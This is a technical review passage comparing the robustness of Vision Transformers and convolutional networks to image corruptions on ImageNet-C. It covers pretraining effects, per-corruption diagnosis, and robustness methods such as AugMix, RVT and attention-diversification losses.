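### The effects of size and pretraining data

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* provides better evidence on size and data, because it tests the same architectures after pretraining on three increasingly large datasets: standard ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on standard ImageNet. The convolutional networks are wide ResNets from Google's Big Transfer (BiT) project, and "x3" means a network has three times the usual number of channels.

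The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, so higher is better. These figures include the four extra corruptions, so they can't be converted into an mCE.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet only (%) | ImageNet-21k (%) | JFT-300M (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 52.2 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 49.3 | 70.0 | 76.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | not tested | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 51.1 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
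| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 53.4 | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 54.5 | 65.3 | 73.4 |

Pretraining data had the largest effect. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet alone raised ViT-B/16 by 13.6 percentage points and ViT-L/16 by 20.7. Switching to JFT-300M added only 1.9 more points for ViT-B/16 but 6.1 for ViT-L/16.

Whether the larger model was more accurate depended on the training data. With ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 was 2.9 points less accurate than ViT-B/16. It was 4.2 points more accurate with ImageNet-21k and 8.4 points more accurate with JFT-300M. Replacing a Base model with a Large one could therefore improve or weaken the baseline.

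The MAE result shows that a large ViT doesn't always need extra images. Mao and colleagues state that their best model, which combines MAE pretraining with DAT, used no extra data. Even without DAT, the MAE model had a clean accuracy of 86.90%. In the Google tests, ViT-L/16 with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet alone reached only 76.50%. The tests differ in other ways, but a plausible explanation is that MAE lets a large ViT learn more from the same images.

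Patch size also affects accuracy and computation, although it barely changes the number of parameters. ViT-L/32 uses a quarter as many patches as ViT-L/16. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 65.1%, compared with 70.0% for ViT-L/16. According to Paul and Chen, ViT-L/16 needs about 62 billion operations per image and ViT-L/32 about 15 billion. "ViT-Large with 300 million parameters" could refer to either model.

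### The case that ViTs are inherently more robust

Several papers from 2021 concluded that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. The strong version of this claim is that self-attention itself makes a network robust, so a ViT would do better than a convolutional network even if both had the same size, data and training.

The Google results support a weaker version of this claim. When pretrained on either of the larger datasets, ViT-L/16 was about 7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet-C than ResNet-101x3, which has nearly 100 million more parameters. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 was 4 points less accurate. The researchers conclude that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets when they have enough pretraining data, and less robust than ResNets of comparable size when they don't. One exception in their results is that ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone did slightly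 better than ResNet-50x3, which is more than twice its size.

Paul and Chen make the stronger claim. They compared ViTs with BiT networks after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and report an mCE of 45.45 for ViT-L/16 and 58.27 for BiT ResNet-101x3. They list almost equal clean accuracies of 85.15% and 84.7%, so better recognition in general doesn't seem to explain the 13-point mCE gap. They attribute ViTs' robustness on ImageNet-C to better pretraining and self-attention.

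But Paul and Chen took those clean accuracies from the papers that introduced the models, so the figures wouldn't be affected by a problem in their own test setup. This matters because BiT networks are unusually sensitive to how a script resizes and crops the images. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found that the same kind of BiT network had a clean accuracy of 78.20% with standard ImageNet preprocessing and 84.19% with the settings that a popular model library recommends for it. If Paul and Chen used unsuitable settings, BiT's mCE would be too high while its listed clean accuracy still looked normal. There is no evidence that this happened, but their published figures don't rule it out.

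Paul and Chen note that the ViTs were also trained with dropout (a form of regularization) and the Adam optimizer, while BiT used no dropout and a different optimizer.

### What happens when the training matches

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these differences by comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT whose recipe was designed for training on ImageNet alone. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters and DeiT-S has 22 million. They trained each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the clean accuracies were almost identical. They then applied more and more of the DeiT-S training recipe to ResNet-50.

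| Model and training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) | Gap to DeiT-S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 52.3 | 4.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | 0 |

The best recipe for ResNet-50 kept its usual optimizer, added RandAugment, MixUp and a smoother learning-rate schedule, and removed more than half of the gap. In the "taught by DeiT-S" row, ResNet-50 learned to imitate the outputs of the trained DeiT-S but remained less robust than its teacher. In the reverse experiment, a DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 scored 49.3, much better than the ResNet-50's 55.6.

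Bai and colleagues therefore conclude that the architecture accounts for most of the ViT's advantage on corrupted images. Their paper also covers adversarial attacks, where the gap did close, so people sometimes cite it for the opposite conclusion. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 32.3% of images under a strong attack, and DeiT-S labelled 40.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with DeiT-S's raised its accuracy to 40.3%. That result concerns images altered to fool a particular model and doesn't carry over to ImageNet-C.

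The recipe search covered only two optimizers, two learning-rate schedules and three kinds of augmentation. A wider search might have narrowed the 4.3-point gap further. But the researchers chose the best ResNet recipe by its results on the robustness tests, an advantage that DeiT-S did not have.

Bai and colleagues call their ImageNet-C score mCE, but it is probably the average error without division by AlexNet's errors. Their ResNet-50 scores 57.9, which is close to the average error of about 60% for a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy and well below that model's mCE of 76.7. Their DeiT-S, trained for 300 epochs, has 79.9% clean accuracy and scores 42.8, close to the 42.7% average error of the AugReg ViT, which has the same clean accuracy. If this reading is right, the gap of 4.3 corresponds to between 5 and 6 points of mCE, and their scores are not directly comparable with those of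 Mao and colleagues.

### The reply from newer convolutional networks

Pinto and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT-S by cutting its training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularization. The criticism applies to the main experiment, but Bai and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with its full 300-epoch recipe. It scored 42.8, still 3 points better than the 45.8 of ResNet-101, a larger network with about the same clean accuracy.

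A stronger objection is that the ResNet design dates from 2015. Pinto and colleagues compared ViTs with Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers but has no self-attention. Every model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and used its own standard training recipe. The table gives the Large versions' accuracy in percent on clean images and on three tests of other kinds of distribution shift.

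| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 46.0 |

ConvNeXt-L did better than ViT-L/16 on all four with about two thirds as many parameters, and was close to Swin-L throughout. After also considering measures such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner". They did not test ImageNet-C, so their results weaken the general claim that ViTs are more robust but don't directly contradict the ImageNet-C results.

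They also tested a common explanation for ViTs' robustness, that self-attention lets a ViT use evidence from the whole image. They trained 13 networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to work out the label. They then replaced one half at random. Replacing the photograph barely affected any of the networks, but replacing the digit reduced the accuracy of them all to roughly chance. Like the convolutional networks, the ViTs had learned to rely on the digit, the simpler half, and ignore the photograph.

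An experiment in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* also casts doubt on the importance of long-range attention. Restricting attention in trained ViTs to nearby patches reduced clean accuracy only gradually. Removing attention between patches from the last few blocks had little effect, but removing it from the first few reduced accuracy severely. The experiment was not repeated on corrupted images, so it doesn't show what makes a ViT robust to noise or fog.

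*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) addresses the cause most directly. The researchers built attention-free convolutional networks that cut the image into patches, use larger filters and have fewer activation and normalization layers. They report that these networks are at least as robust as transformers. Two of them, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, also worked on the 2021 paper that credited self-attention-like architectures. The 2022 result fits the 2021 measurements but not that explanation, because ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ in all these ways as well as in attention.

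The evidence up to 2022 suggests that ViTs are more robust than ResNets on ImageNet-C, even when their size and training are similar, but that self-attention is probably not necessary for this. A good ViT score is therefore weak evidence that attention improves robustness, especially if the comparison is with a ResNet-50. These papers predate the image encoders of 2025 and 2026, so their rankings apply only to networks from their own period.

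### What to record for a ViT baseline

The first thing to record is the exact checkpoint (the file of trained weights) and its source, because the architecture, pretraining data and resolution may not be enough to identify it. Pinto and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 79.4% for a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pretraining and inputs of 384 by 384 pixels. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reports 84.0% for a ViT-B/16 with the same description. The two papers' ViT-L/16 accuracies are much closer, at 85.8% and 85.1%. Pinto and colleagues may therefore have used an unusually weak ViT-B/16 checkpoint, so their comparisons with ViT-L/16 are more informative.

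The entry for pretraining should include the dataset, the number of images and the task, since supervised training and MAE can produce very different models from the same images. It should also include any later training on ImageNet.

The training recipe should list each augmentation and its strength, the regularization, the optimizer and the number of epochs. The number of epochs can matter as much as the augmentation. In tests by Bai and colleagues, moving from the 100-epoch to the standard 300-epoch setup lowered DeiT-S's ImageNet-C score from 48.0 to 42.8. That drop was larger than the remaining gap between DeiT-S and the best ResNet-50.

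Resolution affects both compute and robustness. A ViT-B/16 has 576 patches at 384 by 384 pixels, compared with 196 at 224 by 224, and each attention operation compares about 8.6 times as many pairs of tokens. The effect on robustness varies between datasets. When Pinto and colleagues replaced a ViT-B/16 for 224-pixel images with one fine-tuned for 384-pixel images, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 33.6% on ImageNet-A but fell from 43.1% to 40.6% on ImageNet-R. The resizing and cropping method also needs to be recorded, because it changed clean accuracy by 6 percentage points in the BiT example.

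The script that runs ImageNet-C should also measure clean accuracy. A result well below the published one suggests the wrong checkpoint or preprocessing. Clean accuracy also helps in interpreting the robustness score. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. Of the measures computed on in-distribution images, classification error best predicted error after a shift. The relationship was strong for some pairs and absent for others, so clean accuracy can't replace a robustness test.

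The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. The AugReg ViT-B/16 is the best choice for measuring the effect of DAT, because Mao and colleagues publish matched results with and without DAT. The MAE ViT-Huge is a better baseline for a claim that a method's overall score is among the best. Testing a claim about self-attention requires a ConvNeXt pretrained on the same data as the ViT.

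## Finding the corruptions that defeat a Vision Transformer

The AugReg ViT-B/16's mCE of 54.5 is an average, and the model handles some corruptions much better than others. Results for individual corruptions show where a model fails, and comparing them between models can suggest why.

### Ranking the corruptions

Mao and colleagues found the model least accurate on zoom blur (41.6%), glass blur (43.0%), defocus blur (47.9%) and snow (52.1%). Dividing each error by AlexNet's changes the order. The highest CEs are for zoom blur (73.2), glass blur (69.0), elastic transformation (65.0) and JPEG compression (63.6). Snow drops to seventh because AlexNet did so badly on it.

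Ranking the corruptions by accuracy shows where the model will make the most mistakes, while ranking them by CE shows where it has improved least on AlexNet. The accuracy ranking is more useful to someone choosing a model for an outdoor camera in a cold climate, who should worry about snow before compression, whatever AlexNet's results were.

Subtracting each model's clean error before dividing gives relative CEs of about 108 for JPEG compression, 106 for zoom blur and 104 for elastic transformation. All three exceed 100, so these corruptions reduce the ViT's accuracy by more percentage points than AlexNet's. The ViT had more accuracy to lose, though, since it scores 79.9% on clean images and AlexNet scores 56.5%.

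### How accuracy falls with severity

A severity curve plots a model's accuracy against the strength of one corruption, starting from clean accuracy. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* includes these curves for all 19 corruptions, with separate plots for each pretraining dataset. The curves show differences that an average hides. For example, one model may lose accuracy steadily while another stays accurate until severity 4 and then drops sharply.

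Paul and Chen found such a collapse under strong contrast reduction. They tested a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and published its average error over the five severities and its accuracy at severity 5. Those two figures are enough to calculate its average accuracy at the four milder severities.

| Corruption | Average accuracy at severities 1–4 (%) | Accuracy at severity 5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
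| Contrast | 65.8 | 18.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 71.4 | 39.1 |
| Defocus blur | 63.6 | 36.7 |
| Glass blur | 62.9 | 36.3 |
| Elastic transformation | 71.3 | 49.9 |
| Zoom blur | 62.2 | 47.7 |
| Snow | 61.2 | 52.8 |
| Brightness | 78.1 | 74.5 |

At the milder severities, the model is more accurate on contrast than on snow or any of the three blurs in the table, but at severity 5, contrast is its worst corruption by 17 percentage points. Snow, however, does most of its damage at the milder severities. A test at severity 5 alone would therefore make contrast look like the model's one major weakness, but averaged over all five severities, the model's error on contrast is 43.6%, barely higher than its 42.5% on glass blur.

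The severity levels are not equally strong across corruptions, as the brightness row shows, so a steeper curve for one corruption than for another may reflect how Hendrycks and Dietterich set the levels. Comparing two models' curves for the same corruption avoids this problem.

Paul and Chen's detailed results at severity 5 don't fully support their conclusion that ViTs do better than BiT convolutional networks on every corruption except contrast. On contrast, ViT-L/16 is slightly more accurate than the BiT network closest to it in size (18.9% versus 17.3%), while ViT-B/16 is less accurate than all five BiT networks. ViT-B/16 is also less accurate than all five on each of the three kinds of noise, although one of those networks has less than a third as many parameters.

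### ViTs with different worst corruptions

*Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found no special weakness on contrast in DeiT-S, the small ViT that Bai and colleagues compared with ResNet-50. Contrast had the lowest CE of the 15 corruptions. Multiplying the paper's CEs by AlexNet's errors gives errors that can be compared with those of the other models. The table gives average errors over the five severities, in percent.

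| Corruption | AugReg ViT-B/16 | DeiT-S | ViT-L/16 | BiT ResNet-101x3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zoom blur | 58.4 | 57.4 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Glass blur | 57.0 | 59.4 | 42.5 | 64.3 |
| Defocus blur | 52.1 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Snow | 47.9 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 51.2 |
| Elastic transformation | 42.0 | 43.0 | 33.0 | 49.3 |
| Contrast | 39.8 | 36.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 37.7 | 39.6 | 51.5 |
| JPEG compression | 38.6 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 36.5 |

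Zoom, glass and defocus blur are among the four worst corruptions for all three ViTs, so blur is their most consistent weakness. BiT shares this weakness, with glass blur as its worst corruption. ViT-L/16's largest advantage over BiT is also on glass blur, at 22 percentage points.

The models' results differ most on contrast. ViT-L/16 makes far fewer errors than DeiT-S on most corruptions, but more on contrast and fog, both of which lower an image's contrast. A plausible explanation is the difference in training. DeiT-S is trained with AutoAugment and ColorJitter, which include contrast changes, whereas *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) lists the original ViT as trained without such augmentation. If this explanation is right, the poor results on contrast come from a lack of contrast changes in the training images, not from the architecture.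 Training the same ViT with and without contrast changes would test this.

BiT's errors in the table may be too high. In another experiment, Paul and Chen's BiT network correctly labelled only 79% of 1,000 clean images, although they list its clean accuracy as 84.7%. Their ViT-L/16 came much closer to its listed accuracy, with 83% against 85.2%. The BiT shortfall resembles the preprocessing problem that Pinto and colleagues found. If the same problem affected the ImageNet-C tests, BiT's 1.9-point disadvantage on contrast could disappear.

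### Reliance on texture instead of shape

A classifier can recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. Geirhos and others found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and that reducing this reliance made them more robust to unfamiliar distortions. Noise and blur often damage texture while leaving the outline recognisable, so reliance on texture could also explain why ViTs fail on them.

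The usual test of this reliance has 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A model's shape accuracy is the share of these images it labels by shape. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* gives shape accuracy for six pairs of ViTs with the same model size and pretraining data but different patch sizes. In all six, the ViT with 32-pixel patches had higher shape accuracy than the one with 16-pixel patches but was less accurate on ImageNet-C. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, for example, shape accuracy was 58.3% for ViT-L/32 and 48.3% for ViT-L/16.

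Greater reliance on shape is therefore not enough to make a ViT more accurate on corrupted images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of texture, because models with smaller patches also process more tokens and have higher clean accuracy. The 32-pixel models lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than the smaller-patch models in the four pairs with extra pretraining data, and less in the two pairs trained on ImageNet alone. In one of those two pairs, ViT-L/32 lost 23.5 percentage points and ViT-L/16 lost 27.2. Texture may matter more when training data is limited.

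*How to augment your ViTs?* provides some support for the texture explanation. The researchers repainted training images in random artistic styles, which changes their texture but largely preserves shape. Of all the augmentations they tried, this one produced the most accurate ViT on ImageNet-C when combined with a loss that rewards consistent predictions for different versions of an image. However, the consistency loss also raised the accuracy of many other ViTs by close to 5%, so the change of texture doesn't explain all of the improvement.

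Reliance on texture also doesn't explain why some corruptions reduce accuracy more than others. Pixelation removes fine texture, yet the AugReg ViT labels 65.9% of pixelated images correctly, its second-best result.

### Sensitivity to particular spatial frequencies

An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies are fine details, such as blades of grass. Blur weakens the high frequencies, while fog mainly affects the low ones. A model that depended heavily on one range of frequencies would do badly on corruptions that disturb that range.

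Paul and Chen added a single wave pattern to each of 1,000 images, recorded the error rate, and repeated the test with waves of other frequencies. The median error rate was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. ResNet-50's error rate peaked at high frequencies, while those of the other two models were fairly stable throughout. Paul and Chen suggest that pretraining data may explain much of this stability, since BiT and the ViT both had more of it than ResNet-50.

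The median of 7.6% with waves added is unlikely to be an ordinary error rate, because ViT-L/16 mislabelled 17% of the clean images in Paul and Chen's other experiment. The test is also of little use for judging robustness to blur, where the ViTs do worst, because adding a wave resembles adding noise, while blur removes detail.

Tian and colleagues altered training images by mixing the strength of each frequency's wave pattern in one photograph with its strength in another, while keeping the patterns' positions. Fine-tuning DeiT-S on these images lowered its mCE from 54.6 to 51.2, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 52.2. Training from scratch on the mixed images raised the mCE to 61.8.

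Their results with noise fit the frequency explanation better. Training DeiT-S on noise designed to raise its loss improved its overall score but made it slightly worse on fog. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found that this kind of training does not help with low-frequency corruptions. Frequency may therefore explain why robustness to noise does not carry over to fog, but these experiments do not explain the weakness on blur.

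### Attention on a few tokens

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) propose that ViTs are fragile because they concentrate attention on a few tokens. They plotted the attention weights of FAN, a ViT variant designed for robustness, as a 196 × 196 grid in which each row shows how much one output token draws on each input token. Almost all rows concentrated on the same few columns, and adding Gaussian noise to the image moved the attention to different columns. They found the same concentration in DeiT and other ViTs.

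The cosine similarity between two sets of attention weights is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they don't overlap. Across ImageNet, the similarity between attention on clean and corrupted images was very low.

That shows that corruption harms both attention and accuracy, but not that one causes the other. Noise changes the tokens themselves, so it could cause both the shift in attention and the errors. Guo and colleagues provide a better test by changing the model so that each token includes information from its neighbours, and by penalising attention rows for being too similar. Attention became much more stable, but FAN's mCE fell only from 46.1 to 43.7. Either the remaining instability still causes many of the errors or unstable attention accounts for only a small part of them.

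Their main example is Gaussian noise, on which the AugReg ViT has its lowest CE. Explaining ViTs' worst failures would require showing that blur displaces attention more than noise does.

### Damage to some patches and to all of them

Attention can also protect a ViT if part of the image remains clean. Gu and colleagues tested this by corrupting only some of an image's 196 patches. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same recipe, giving clean accuracies of 79.9% and 78.8%, and paired the smaller DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 in the same way. They took 10,000 images that both models in a pair labelled correctly, chose patches at random, and applied each of the 15 corruptions to them at severity 5. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of these images that a model mislabelled after corruption.

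| Corrupted patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 (whole image) | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

ResNet-50's fooling rate was about two and a half times DeiT-S's when about half the patches were corrupted, but only 1.3 times as high when the whole image was. Corrupting the last 36 patches raised DeiT-S's fooling rate by 16.8 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 6.4. DeiT-S seems to make good use of a few clean patches, so it loses much of its advantage when none are left. ImageNet-C corruptions usually affect the whole image, so its scores may understate how well a ViT handles local damage, such as a dirty spot on a lens.

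Attention maps from the same study suggest a mechanism. DeiT gave less attention to corrupted patches that covered the main object, while ResNet treated them much like clean ones. This is compatible with the instability Guo and colleagues found, because they corrupted the whole image, leaving the network no clean patches to use.

Training results from Tian and colleagues are consistent with this. Adding noise to half the patches in each training image gave DeiT-S an mCE of 52.0, hardly better than the 52.2 from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding noise to every patch in half the images gave 48.1. A ViT that can already ignore damaged patches would learn little from images that still contain clean patches.

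The patch experiment may overstate DeiT's advantage. The corrupted squares line up exactly with DeiT's patches, so each of its initial tokens is either entirely clean or entirely corrupted, while ResNet's filters cross the artificial edges between squares. When Gu and colleagues tested adversarial patches, which they designed to fool the model, one such patch fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images when aligned with its grid and on 47.9% when placed at random. The published averages over 15 corruptions also can't explain why blurring a whole image does more harm than pixelating it.

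### Diagnosing a new model

None of these explanations accounts for the full pattern of errors, so each new ViT has to be diagnosed separately. The first step is to plot accuracy against severity for each of the 15 corruptions, starting from clean accuracy. Plotting the same curves for a convolutional network with similar clean accuracy and training helps to separate the ViT's weaknesses from corruptions that are hard for both models.

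The next step is to set aside the model's errors on clean images. Zoom blur raises the AugReg ViT's error from 20.1% to 58.4%, so the model misclassifies at least 48% of the images it labelled correctly without blur. The share could be higher if blur also corrects some wrong predictions. Saving the predicted label for every image, with and without corruption, gives the exact figure and shows whether the new errors fall mainly in certain classes.

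Attention maps can then suggest a cause, but they are easy to misread. Paul and Chen show maps only for corrupted images that the ViT labelled correctly and BiT did not, so they can't explain why the ViT fails on other images. A random sample that includes failures would be more informative. The choice of layer also matters. Guo and colleagues illustrate their argument with FAN's last attention layer, but *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found that removing attention between patches in the last few blocks of the ViTs it examined had little effect on clean accuracy. A large change in the last layer's attention weights might therefore not affect the prediction.

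Comparing maps between architectures is harder still. For DeiT, Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers. Rollout doesn't work on a network without attention, so they averaged feature maps for ResNet. They rejected gradient maps, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, because they were too noisy on corrupted images. Some of the difference they saw between DeiT and ResNet could therefore come from using different methods to make the maps.

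The strongest evidence comes from retraining a model with one part changed. To test whether cutting images into separate patches harms robustness, Tian and colleagues retrained DeiT-S with each patch overlapping its neighbours by one pixel on every side, and kept the number of tokens and the training recipe the same. The CE fell by 7.0 points for pixelation and 4.4 for JPEG compression, but by only 0.7 for glass blur, and it rose by 0.7 for elastic transformation. Hard patch boundaries therefore seem to contribute to errors on blocky images, but contribute little to errors on glass blur.

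Small differences on a single corruption need repeated training runs before they count as evidence. In the same experiment, the CE for fog was 46.0 with no overlap, 43.3 with one pixel, 46.0 with two and 43.2 with four. The overlap is unlikely to have caused these differences, so a change of about three points on one corruption may be due to chance.

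## Choosing a method to improve robustness

Diagnosing a ViT can show which corruptions it handles badly, but not how to make it handle them better. Researchers have tried random changes to the training images, changes to the network's layers, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to raise its loss. DAT is a form of adversarial training that reuses an idea from one of the networks with changed layers.

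### Data augmentation

Data augmentation leaves the network and its speed at test time unchanged, so it is the easiest option to try. AugMix, which Hendrycks and others introduced in 2019, makes several copies of each training image and applies a short random series of simple edits, such as rotation or shearing, to each copy. It blends the copies using random weights, then blends the result with the original image. A long series of edits can make an object unrecognisable, but blending in the original keeps it partly visible. AugMix leaves out edits such as brightness and contrast changes because they overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

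AugMix also penalises inconsistent predictions. It makes two blends of each image and compares the class probabilities that the network predicts for the original ($p_0$) and the two blends ($p_1$ and $p_2$) with their average, $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,m)\Big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty is zero only if the network predicts the same probabilities for all three images. Processing three versions of every image roughly triples the computation in each training step.

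DeepAugment distorts training images in ways that would be hard to specify as simple edits. It passes each image through a network built for a task such as compressing or enlarging photographs, while randomly changing that network's weights and internal values. The output usually still shows the object, but with altered textures and colours.

The table gives results for ResNet-50. The AugMix row comes from *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021), and the other rows come from the DAT paper by Mao and colleagues.

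| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 76.13 | 76.70 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.66 | 60.37 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | 53.55 |

AugMix alone lowers the mCE by 11.4 points and DeepAugment alone by 16.3. Together they lower it by about 23 points, so most of each method's benefit remains. The combination reduces clean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

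Mao, Qi and colleagues list 53.6 as the score for "DeepAugment", but that is the score for DeepAugment and AugMix combined. A reader who copied it would overestimate DeepAugment by about 7 points.

These improvements may not carry over to a ViT, because AugReg already includes strong augmentation. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* trained ViT-B/16s on ImageNet with several recipes. The mCE was 74.1 for a plain ViT, 64.1 with CutMix (which pastes part of one training image into another), 61.8 with MixUp, and 52.5 with the AugReg recipe. Combining CutMix with RandAugment brought no further improvement, and adding random pixel noise to the AugReg recipe gave an mCE of 52.8. Random changes to the training images seem to have diminishing returns for a ViT, so a baseline that already uses AugReg probably needs a different kind of change.

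### Robust Vision Transformer (RVT)

Mao, Qi and colleagues looked for the parts of a ViT that help or harm robustness. They changed one part at a time in DeiT-Ti, a very small ViT, and retrained it. They measured its accuracy on clean images and on images altered by FGSM, an adversarial attack that changes every pixel in a single step.

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
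|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 |
| Convolutions to turn patches into tokens | 73.6 | 23.2 |
| Coarser grid of tokens in the last two blocks | 74.8 | 24.3 |
| Eight attention operations per block | 73.9 | 25.2 |
| Convolution inside the feed-forward network | 73.9 | 31.9 |
| Average of all tokens instead of a class token | 72.4 | 28.4 |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 |

RVT combines the five helpful changes and avoids local windows. Swin uses local windows, and its results are consistent with them reducing robustness. Swin-B is more accurate than DeiT-B on clean images (83.4% versus 82.0%) but has a worse mCE (54.4 versus 48.5).

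Mao, Qi and colleagues chose RVT's parts using an adversarial attack, which is a different test from ImageNet-C. They say that results on their robustness tests usually agree, and RVT has a lower mCE than DeiT at every size. But the improvement shrinks as the network grows. Compared with DeiT, RVT lowers the mCE from 71.1 to 58.2 for the Tiny size, from 54.6 to 50.1 for Small, and from 48.5 to 47.3 for Base. The improvement at the Tiny size is partly due to extra capacity, since RVT-Ti has 8.6 million parameters and DeiT-Ti has 5.7 million. RVT is therefore most useful for someone who needs a small network and can train it from scratch.

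An enhanced version, RVT*, adds two more techniques. Position-aware attention scaling multiplies each attention score by a learned number that depends only on the positions of the two patches:

$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{Softmax}\left(QK^{\top}\odot\frac{W_p}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$W_p$ contains one number for each pair of positions, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the earlier example with three patches, noise in the second patch raised its attention weight from 0.245 to 0.468. If the entry in $W_p$ for that weight were 0.25 and the others were 1, the noisy patch's score would fall from 2 to 0.5 and its weight from 0.468 to 0.164. However, $W_p$ stays fixed after training, so it reduces attention between certain positions whether or not the patches there are damaged.

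The other technique, patch-wise augmentation, applies small random crops, flips and Gaussian noise to individual patches instead of the whole image. Mao, Qi and colleagues criticise RandAugment for overlapping with ImageNet-C, but their own method also overlaps with it, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. Their noise is very weak, and the two techniques together improve the mCE by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, so any unfair advantage is small.

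### FAN, TAP and ADL

Fully Attentional Networks (FAN) apply attention between channels, the separate features in each token, as well as between tokens. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, FAN-B-Hybrid has an mCE of 46.1 with 50 million parameters. RVT-B* and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network without attention, both have an mCE of 46.8 with about 90 million parameters. FAN's main advantage in this comparison is its smaller size, and its score isn't strong evidence that more attention makes a network robust.

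Guo and colleagues designed two additions to stop a transformer from concentrating on a few fragile tokens. One of them, Token-aware Average Pooling (TAP), runs before self-attention in every block. It computes several versions of each token, one unchanged and the others averaged with neighbours at increasing distances. A small predictor then weights these versions for each token, so a token with little useful information can gain some from nearby patches. TAP adds about 1% more computation and 0.3 million parameters to FAN.

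The Attention Diversification Loss (ADL) changes the training objective and adds nothing to the network. It penalises output tokens for drawing on the same input tokens. For a layer with $N$ tokens, let $\hat{A}_i$ be the attention weights of token $i$, with small weights set to zero, and $\bar{A}$ the average over all tokens. The loss is the average cosine similarity between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{A}_i\cdot\bar{A}}{\|\hat{A}_i\|\,\|\bar{A}\|}$$

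Comparing each token with the average takes much less computation than comparing every pair. The loss must ignore small weights because many tiny values would otherwise make unrelated attention patterns look similar. With 196 tokens and the recommended threshold of $2/N$, the cutoff is about 1%.

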